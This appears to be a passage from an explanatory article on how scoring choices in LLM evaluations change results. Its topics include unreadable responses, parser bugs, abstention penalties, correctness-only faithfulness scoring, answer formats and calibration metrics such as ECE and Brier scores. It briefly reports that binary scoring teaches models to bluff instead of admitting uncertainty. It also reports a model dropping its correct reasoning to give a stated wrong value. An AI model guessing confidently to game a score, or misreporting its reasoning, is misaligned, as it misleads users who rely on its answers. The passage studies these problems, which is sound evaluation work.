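The choice changed the sign of one result for Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the model's answers to direct questions with its answers in a reasoning loop (the changes were calculated from unrounded figures).

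| | Direct question | Reasoning loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable responses | 1.0% | 3.4% | +2.4 pp |
| Safe, if unreadable counts as unsafe | 93.5% | 91.8% | −1.6 pp |
| Safe, if unreadable responses are left out | 94.4% | 95.0% | +0.6 pp |

Counting unreadable responses as unsafe gives an overall safe rate of (1 − *u*) × *s*, where *u* is the unreadable share and *s* is the safe rate among readable responses. The reasoning loop raised *s* slightly but cut the readable share from 99.0% to 96.6%, so the overall safe rate fell.

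Both changes are smaller than 2 points, which Gringras chose as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. This is also the only one of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold where the rule turned a fall into a rise. Under map-reduce, for example, Opus 4.6's safe rate fell either way, by 14.7 points with unreadable responses counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points with them excluded.

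Counting every response resembles intention-to-treat analysis in medical trials, which keeps patients in the results even if they stop taking the drug. It is the right rule for an operator who needs a usable answer every time, although it may label a response unsafe when it was only badly formatted. Leaving out unreadable responses is better for studying what the model would choose, but only if those responses would have been about as safe as the rest. If hard questions produce long, unreadable reasoning, the remaining questions will be easier and the model will look safer than it is.

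A configuration error in the test seems to have caused most of Gemini's unreadable responses. It limited Gringras's scaffolds to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Gemini's answers came through three services, and 88 of the 108 unreadable ones came through the service where Gringras reports that this limit applied. The failure rate was 3.0% there and 0.6% on each of the other two. Many of the unreadable answers were probably cut off, which is a reason to exclude them or, better, to rerun them with the intended limit.

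Without a rerun, an evaluator can still report a range. If every unreadable response was unsafe in the reasoning loop but safe in the direct condition, the loop lowered Gemini's safe rate by about 2.7 points. Under the opposite assumption, the loop raised the rate by about 1.7 points, so the data cannot show whether it made Gemini's responses more or less safe.

Answers that a program misreads can distort results more than answers it can't read. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras's program fell back on searching for any single capital letter. It read responses that began "I can determine that" as choosing option I, although the questions had no such option. One framework tended to produce long responses and another tended to return a single letter, so the bug created much of a 48-point gap between them. Fixing it cut the gap to 15 points. In the same test, a formatting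 error left the answer options out of questions about social bias. No model chose "unknown", which at first looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and responses.

### When one model skips the hardest test

A justified exclusion can still make an average misleading. Gringras discovered that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and removed all 2,000 of those records. Sycophancy was by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, with only 33.8% of direct answers scored as safe across the other five models, so leaving it out can inflate Gemini 3 Pro's average.

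Gemini 3 Pro's overall safe rate on direct questions was 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Opus 4.6, but Gemini's figure covers three benchmarks and Opus's covers four. Gringras's results imply that Opus scored about 94% on the three shared benchmarks, which puts it about 4 points ahead of Gemini instead of 4 behind. Gringras labels the missing benchmark clearly, but a reader who copied only the overall scores would rank the two models in the wrong order.

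### Scoring "I don't know"

A model that declines to answer a factual question avoids making a false claim, but most benchmarks score this the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries and loses no points when it is wrong.

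OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. SimpleQA records whether a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained, so readers can see each model's abstention rate.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini correctly answered 46% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini 24%.

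A penalty for wrong answers combines accuracy and errors in one score. If each wrong answer loses λ points, the scores per 100 questions are 22 − 26λ for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 − 75λ for o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when λ is above about 0.04.

| Penalty per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.04 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
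| 1 | −4.0 | −51.0 |
| 3 | −56.0 | −201.0 |

So o4-mini ranks first only for someone who would accept about 25 wrong answers to gain one more right one. That might be reasonable for a user who checks every answer and only wants leads, but not for most people who ask a chatbot for facts. OpenAI published rounded percentages, so the true crossover could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

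A high penalty can also reward too much caution. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero, which would beat both models once the penalty passed about 0.85. As with refusals, a test that only penalises errors favours such a model even though it is useless.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would say to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a wrong answer costing *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

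*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model scores highest by following the instruction. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. The crossover in the SimpleQA example corresponds to a threshold of about 4%.

Rescoring old answers with different penalties shows which set of answers is better at each penalty, but not how the models would have behaved under it. If the instructions had mentioned a penalty, o4-mini might have abstained much more often. A fair test of the models would need a new run with the penalty stated in the instructions.

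Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks in September 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but they suspected its rubric would often rate an honest abstention below a reasonable answer with some invented details. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests will have little influence if developers still compete on scores that reward guessing.

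Newer work doesn't use a single rule either. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as an accurate response. In one of its tests, models receive 100 questions without supporting text and are expected to abstain on all of them. A model that always abstains scores 100%, while one that answers correctly from memory counts as hallucinating. This makes sense for a tool that should only use documents it has been given. But on an ordinary accuracy benchmark, a model that abstained on all the same questions would score zero.

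Errors in the answer key matter more when wrong answers carry a penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a response can fail an exact-match test because the key lacks a valid alternative wording. Models that answer more often are more exposed to such errors. If a tenth of the answers marked wrong in the SimpleQA comparison were actually right, the penalty at which the order changes would rise from 0.04 to about 0.16.

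### Scoring only the correct answers

Some tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful exclude the cases where the model answered incorrectly. Young found that changing the scorer in this kind of test reordered the models. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, keep the scorer fixed and examine the effect of scoring only the cases where the model answered correctly.

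The test used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each model first solved the original problem, then received a version with one intermediate value changed. The model passed if it reached the new answer, which was calculated with a program. The table shows the results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 |
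| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The pass rate is 507 out of 1,000 (50.7%) across all problems, and 299 out of 515 (58.1%) across only the problems that the model originally got right. The labels are the same in both cases, so the 7.4-point difference comes entirely from excluding problems.

Let *A* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two pass rates is

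P(*A* = 1 and *C* = 1) / P(*C* = 1) − P(*A* = 1) = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

The covariance is positive if passes and right answers tend to occur on the same problems, which they do partly because some problems are easier. On problems with one editable step, GLM-5.3 answered 75% correctly and passed on 92%, compared with 42% and 32% on problems with seven. Keeping only right answers therefore gives the easier problems more weight. Differences in the number of steps account for about 43% of the gap, and Pan and Pan could not attribute the rest.

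The experiment demonstrates this selection effect better than it tests faithfulness. The model receives the edited problem as a new task, so it can pass by solving it, whatever role its written reasoning plays. The pass rate is therefore partly a second measure of arithmetic skill, and its link with correctness is unsurprising, though the formula holds whatever the test measures.

All four models that made some mistakes had higher pass rates when only right answers counted.

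| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Pass rate, all | Pass rate, right answers only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 pp |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 pp |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 pp |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 pp |

The 95% intervals for the DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2 gaps include zero. Pan and Pan counted unreadable responses as failures. Excluding these responses changed each of the four gaps by less than a point, and all stayed positive.

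DeepSeek-v4-pro has the highest pass rate on all problems but the third highest on problems answered correctly. However, the top three rates on correctly answered problems are within 0.7 points of each other, and with so few problems, chance could easily produce that order.

### When selection reverses a ranking

The condition for a reversal is easiest to see with odds. If a model passes on a share *p* of all problems, its odds of passing are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose its original answers are right on a share *g*₁ of the problems where it passes and *g*₀ of those where it fails. Then *p* × *g*₁ of all problems are both passed and right, and (1 − *p*) × *g*₀ are failed and right. Among right answers, the odds of passing are therefore

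*p*/(1 − *p*) × *g*₁/*g*₀.

Scoring only right answers multiplies each model's odds by its own ratio *L* = *g*₁/*g*₀. If two models have the same *L*, their order can't change. If model B has the higher pass rate overall, model A overtakes it only when

*L*ᴀ / *L*ʙ > (B's overall odds) / (A's overall odds).

Pan and Pan derive this for idealised models that pass exactly when they rely on their written reasoning, but the same algebra applies to observed pass rates. In their results, DeepSeek-v4-pro's overall odds of passing are 1.21 times those of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's *L* is 1.22 times DeepSeek-v4-pro's, just enough to move GLM-5.3 ahead.

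They also give a hypothetical example with a much larger reversal. The table converts it to 10,000 problems for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, all problems | 4,500 (45.0%) | 7,000 (70.0%) |
| Passed and right | 4,050 | 77 |
| Failed and right | 3,988 | 173 |
| Pass rate, right answers only | 50.4% | 30.8% |

Model B leads by 25 points overall but trails by 20 points when scoring is restricted to correct answers. It gets only 250 of the 10,000 original problems right, so the restricted score excludes 97.5% of its responses.

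This example assumes that a model relying on its reasoning, with no shortcut to the answer, is right only 0.1% of the time. Pan and Pan compared model B with 39,999 hypothetical rivals, and 41% of them overtook it in this way. When they raised this accuracy to 5%, the share fell to 3.6%, and at 10% only three rivals overtook model B. A large reversal therefore seems to require quite extreme conditions, and Pan and Pan did not observe one in real models.

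Scoring only correct answers can hide serious failures even when it doesn't reverse a conclusion. In a small exploratory test, Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. The model gave that value as its answer in all 12 cases. In one, it had worked out the correct answer in its reasoning and then replaced it. A score computed only on correct answers would exclude all 12 cases, including the one where the answer clearly contradicted the reasoning.

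The restriction is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a model's correct answers come from sound reasoning, but it is misleading as a measure of how faithful the model is in general. Pan and Pan recommend that evaluators score every response where possible and state the restriction where it isn't. They acknowledge that scoring every response is hard outside artificial problems, because most questions in ordinary language have no single correct answer after an edit.

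### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras also ran a smaller test in which five models answered matched questions in two formats, one with a list of options and one in their own words. The table shows how often they resisted agreeing with the user on 70 sycophancy questions.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 pp |
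| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 pp |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice and trails it by 15 points in open answers. Mistral also overtakes DeepSeek.

The scorer changed along with the format. A program compared the multiple-choice letters with a key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers using a rubric. Opus may have been more independent when it didn't see the option that agreed with the user. It may also have given balanced answers, which the judge accepted as independent but the multiple-choice format didn't allow. Or the judge may have been too lenient, and more so with some models than others. The results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

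Gringras found that independent and sycophantic open answers had almost the same average length, so longer responses don't explain the higher scores. But no person rescored the open answers. To separate the effect of format from that of the scorer, people could match each open answer to one of the original options, or mark it as matching neither, and then apply the same key to both formats.

The multiple-choice ranking is also unstable. In the main study of 500 sycophancy questions, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% on direct multiple-choice questions. The smaller test combined direct answers with answers merged from three copies of the model, so each percentage comes from 140 responses to 70 questions. With 70 independent questions, a 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The two models' scores changed by very different amounts, and this is better evidence that the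 testing method matters than either gap is of which model is more sycophantic.

Switching to open answers can raise or lower scores. On BBQ, the social bias benchmark, the average safe rate rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, and every model scored at least 97.5%, which left almost no room to distinguish them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Part of the drop came from questions that referred to options the model could no longer see. Removing three such questions cut the gap on direct answers from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

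A scaffold can also change the answer format without the evaluator noticing. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split a question into parts, although the final step still received the full question. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness to test whether their removal explained map-reduce's poor results.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
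|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

The numbers are safe or correct answers out of 200. Restoring the options recovered about 91% of the loss for Opus, between 40% and 66% for GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek, and none for Llama. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. For Opus, most of the apparent loss of safety on these questions seems to come from how map-reduce presented them. An operator who uses the same scaffold would still get the worse answers, but could avoid many of them by keeping the options in the prompts.

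## Calibration error and the Brier score

The scores in the previous sections don't measure a model's stated confidence. Confidence matters for safety because people and software act on it, so a wrong answer does more damage when the model gives it with high confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

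*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes how poor calibration causes harm. People are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds certain and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. In law, for example, models have cited invented court decisions with complete confidence. When several models work in a chain, a program may use one model's confidence to decide whether to act, ask a person or stop. An overconfident mistake then passes to the next step.

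Developers rarely report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They want benchmarks to publish a calibration score next to the main score. But the two most common scores, expected calibration error and the Brier score, can rank the same models in opposite orders.

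### Two scores, two winners

For each answer *i*, both scores use the model's confidence *c*ᵢ, from 0 to 1, and a value *z*ᵢ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin *m*, the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence, confₘ, and the share of right answers, accₘ. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n*ₘ in each bin:

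ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |accₘ − confₘ|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

Lower is better for both, and zero is perfect. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 60% | 85% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 60% | 15% |
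| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0225 |

Model A states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Model B's answers at 85% confidence are all right and its answers at 15% are all wrong, so its ECE is 15 percentage points. ECE therefore favors A, even though only B's confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors B, at 0.0225 to A's 0.24.

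The difference affects anyone who has to act on the answers. Suppose a user trusts the stated confidence, checking an answer costs $1, and acting on a wrong one costs $5. Acting on an unchecked answer from model A has an expected cost of $2 (40% of $5), so the user checks all 100 answers and spends $100. With model B, the user acts on the 60 confident answers without checking them, checks the other 40, and spends $40.

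B's calibration error can still cost the user money. If acting on a wrong answer costs $10, a stated 15% chance of error has an expected cost of $1.50, which is more than the $1 cost of checking. The user therefore now checks B's confident answers too. All 60 are right, so B's underconfidence wastes $60.

### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *c*. The expected Brier score is

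*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports confidence *c*, the expected Brier score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on *c*, and the first is lowest when *c* = *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p* honestly. This would fail if the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome instead of its square. If *p* is 0.6, the expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2*c*, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

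A model that can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones can still get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ECE therefore doesn't reward the model for honestly reporting how confident it is in each one.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) explains proper scores as the loss from decisions based on a forecast. The Brier score averages this loss over users with different stakes. Suppose that a mistake carries a loss of 1 and that the loss from checking an answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A user who relies on the stated confidence then loses more per answer than someone who knows which answers are right, by an average of half the Brier score. This extra loss is 0.12 for model A and about 0.01 for model B.

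### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

If *a* is the overall accuracy, the parts are

- reliability = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*)(confₘ − accₘ)²
- resolution = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*)(accₘ − *a*)²
- uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

The Brier score splits exactly into reliability, resolution and uncertainty if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

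Models A and B both have an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24. B has a reliability term of 0.15², or 0.0225, but its resolution of 0.24 cancels the uncertainty, so its Brier score is 0.0225. ECE uses the same calibration gaps as the reliability term but leaves out resolution, which is why A has the better ECE and B has the better Brier score.

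Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, produced this reversal with a real image classifier. They adjusted the model's confidence using 10,000 images and tested the result on another 40,000. One adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant. Another replaces every confidence with the model's average accuracy. Neither changes which label the model picks, so accuracy stays at 85.14%.

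| Adjustment | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Always the average accuracy | 0.002 | 0.275 |

(These Brier scores include the probabilities of all 1,000 possible labels, so they are not comparable with the ones above.)

Stating the average accuracy as the confidence for every image discards everything the model had learned about individual images, yet this method has by far the best ECE. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE could present it as a breakthrough. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported only these two measures or close variants. They don't dispute those papers' findings, but they want new work to report a proper score as well.

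The two kinds of score also disagree about models that people might choose between in practice. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. They used 6,000 hypotheses, half of them supported by the data. They also trained several versions of a model called Ibis0 on this task, including one that writes its probability as text and a classifier that outputs a number directly. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

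| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Ibis0, text without reasoning | 0.032 | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.260 | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 |

The text version of Ibis0 has about half the classifier's calibration error, but the classifier has the better Brier score because its higher resolution outweighs its worse reliability. The 95% intervals for the two versions don't overlap on either score, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The forecaster that always states 50% has the lowest calibration error of all but is useless for choosing between hypotheses.

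Opus 5 has the opposite problem. Its forecasts contain nearly as much information as those of the text version of Ibis0, but its probabilities are so poorly calibrated that its Brier score is worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. If rescaling removed its calibration error without affecting its resolution, its Brier score would be about 0.20. Separating calibration error from resolution is useful to a developer because calibration error is often easy to correct afterwards, given enough examples with known answers, while poor resolution is not.

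### How bins change the result

ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model C's confidence is 62% on half of the questions, and it gets 80% of those right. Its confidence is 78% on the other half, and it gets 60% of those right. Model D's confidence is always 75%.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with five equal bins | 0 | 0.05 |
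| ECE with ten equal bins | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.21 |

With five bins, all of C's answers fall in the bin from 60% to 80%. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so C appears perfectly calibrated, although it is more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often. Using ten bins separates the more confident answers from the less confident ones and reverses the ranking.

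The choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers can also change whether an adjustment seems to improve calibration. Chidambaram and Ge tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. It cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.051 with 15 bins of equal width, but appeared to raise it to 0.120 with equal numbers of images in each bin.

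Large differences in ECE often remain when the number of bins changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the ECE of two language models with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. Both models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English, whichever number of bins was used. With ten or more bins, the average ECE for the other languages stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 for one model and between 0.268 and 0.283 for the other.

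Small samples inflate ECE. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the stated confidence by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads 100 answers evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.10. With 10,000 answers, it is about 0.01. Using more bins makes the problem worse because each bin contains fewer answers.

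This bias also favours models that give the same confidence every time. Model A puts all its answers in one bin, so its expected ECE over another 100 questions would be only about 0.04. An equally well calibrated model that used the whole scale would have an expected ECE more than twice as high, although its confidence would be far more informative.

### Smoothing instead of bins

Without bins, or with very narrow ones, ECE can jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model states 50.1% confidence on half of the questions and gets them all right, then states 49.9% on the rest and gets them all wrong. If the scorer treats the two levels separately, ECE is 0.499, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a model that always states 50%. If the model had stated 50% every time, ECE would be zero, because half of its answers are right. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites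 a general proof that a model can be a very small change in confidence away from perfect calibration and still have an ECE close to 0.5.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how far a model's stated probabilities are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the example, that distance is at most 0.001, because moving every forecast by 0.1 percentage points would make the model calibrated. Smooth calibration error approximates this distance. It is the largest systematic error found when similar confidence levels must receive similar weights, so a tiny shift in confidence can't change the score much.

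Igoe and colleagues used a related method that estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from all the forecasts, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. This removes the bin edges, but the evaluator still has to decide how quickly the weights should fall as the difference in confidence grows. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes this as trading one choice for another.

Smoothing doesn't remove the small-sample bias either. The constant 50% forecast had a calibration error of zero on Igoe and colleagues' balanced test. When they redrew the test questions at random, the 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.019, entirely above the true value of zero. Smoothing also leaves resolution out of the score, so it cannot prevent the reversal between models A and B.

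### How accuracy affects both scores

The comparisons so far mostly involved models with equal accuracy or forecasts of the same events. When models rate their own answers, a more accurate model can score better with exactly the same stated confidence. If a model has accuracy *a* and always states confidence *q*, then

ECE = |*a* − *q*| and Brier = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*).

Suppose two models always state 90%, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

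| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The more accurate model is better calibrated, since 90% confidence is closer to 80% accuracy than to 60%. However, it is no better at recognising its own mistakes, because neither model's confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

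The formula shows that higher accuracy makes the Brier score worse when the stated confidence is below 50%. A model that states 40% on every question and is always wrong scores 0.16, which is better than model A's 0.24, even though A is right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar case when they tested LLaMA-3 in different languages. The model's ECE was worst in Chinese, at 0.419, but its Brier score there, 0.196, was its second best outside English. They explain that its answers were mostly wrong and its confidence uniformly low, so the squared errors stayed modest. They advise against interpreting calibration scores when accuracy is no better than chance.

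### Matching models on accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often differences in accuracy decide which model looks better calibrated. It compared eight pairs of model settings on five benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning. Three pairs differed in model size, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The other five used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, or with high and low reasoning effort.

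They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, reading the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was right, and sampling ten answers to see how many matched the first. Across the 40 combinations of pair and benchmark, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger lead in ECE, with a correlation of magnitude 0.67.

They then repeated each comparison in three ways that control for accuracy:

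- Shared outcomes: they kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Reweighting: they kept every answer but gave more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers, until its weighted accuracy equalled the weaker model's.
- Shared answers: both models rated the same set of answers, which included one from each model.

If the stronger model has accuracy *a*₁ and the weaker one *a*₂, reweighting multiplies the weight of the stronger model's right answers by *a*₂/*a*₁ and that of its wrong answers by (1 − *a*₂)/(1 − *a*₁). The table shows the ECE of two pairs of models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the models state their confidence as a number.

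| Model | Accuracy | Original ECE | Shared outcomes | Reweighted | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.452 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.402 | 0.474 | 0.325 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model leads by 12 points on the original expected calibration error (ECE). Its lead disappears on shared outcomes, and after reweighting it trails by 7 points. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B also looks like a clear improvement until the comparison controls for accuracy. But the larger Qwen2.5 model and Qwen3-8B with reasoning both keep their lead when the models rate the same answers.

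The Brier scores show how reweighting reverses the result. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5 72B's right answers had an average Brier score of about 0.035 and its wrong answers about 0.64, so it was typically about 80% confident when wrong. At its real accuracy, its overall average is 0.205. Reweighting roughly doubles the weight of each wrong answer and cuts the weight of each right answer to a little more than half, which raises the average to 0.387, above the smaller model's 0.312.

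The study made 720 comparisons using two scores and three forms of control, and 265 of them (37%) reversed the original ranking. Reversals were about as common between models of different sizes as between reasoning settings. They were much less common when the two accuracies were within 10 points of each other, but they didn't keep increasing as the gap grew past 10 points.

Many of the reversals could be noise. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. Of the 120 combinations of pair, benchmark and confidence method, 86 had at least one reversal in ECE, but only 31 had one in which both the original gap and the controlled gap were clearly different from zero. For the Brier score, the figures were 84 and 45.

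One of the eight pairs also appears to contain an error. In the published TriviaQA results, the controlled scores for GPT-OSS 20B and 120B repeat each model's scores from its own comparison of high and low effort, so they don't match the two models to each other. This pair accounts for 90 of the 720 comparisons. Even if all 90 were wrongly counted as reversals, 175 of the other 630 (28%) would still be reversals.

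### What matching assumes

Reweighting assumes that if a model were less accurate, its confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong answers would each stay the same. Yang and colleagues state this assumption, but it is a strong one, because a well-calibrated model that became less accurate would also become less confident.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. One always states 90% confidence and gets 90 right, while the other always states 60% and gets 60 right. Both are perfectly calibrated and so have a calibration error of zero, even though the first model gets right every question the second does and 30 more.

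| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Original ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE after reweighting to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| ECE on shared outcomes | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Reweighting makes the stronger model look badly overconfident, because it lowers the model's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 90%. Restricting the test to shared outcomes leaves 60 questions that both models got right and 10 that both got wrong, so accuracy is 86% and the weaker model looks underconfident. Both controls create a difference in measured calibration between two perfectly calibrated models, and they rank the models in opposite orders.

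In the study, reweighting and shared outcomes agreed 79% of the time on whether to overturn the original ECE ranking. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted score by default and using shared outcomes as a check. Agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but they can share the same bias because both select or weight answers by whether they were correct. Like scoring only correct answers, this changes which questions count.

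Rating shared answers avoids that selection, but it tests how well a model judges answers it is given. A model may do this well and still be overconfident in its own answers, so Yang and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic.

The reversals show that a lower ECE is weak evidence of better self-knowledge when the models' accuracies differ. They don't establish that Qwen2.5 72B is worse calibrated than the 7B version, because the larger model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on the answers the two models actually gave.

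### Whether accuracy belongs in the score

Someone choosing a model may want the score to reflect accuracy. If checking an answer costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $5, a user who trusts the two earlier models that always state 90% will act on every answer without checking. Over 100 questions, mistakes cost $100 with the more accurate model and $200 with the other. Reweighting the more accurate model's results to 60% accuracy would give both models the same score and hide this $100 difference.

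Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration scores should play no part in comparing finished systems. A miscalibrated system can lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one, as model B does. If one system is better calibrated and another makes fewer errors, separate scores for calibration and error don't determine which to use, while a proper score gives a single answer. They would reserve calibration scores for development, to check whether a system needs rescaling.

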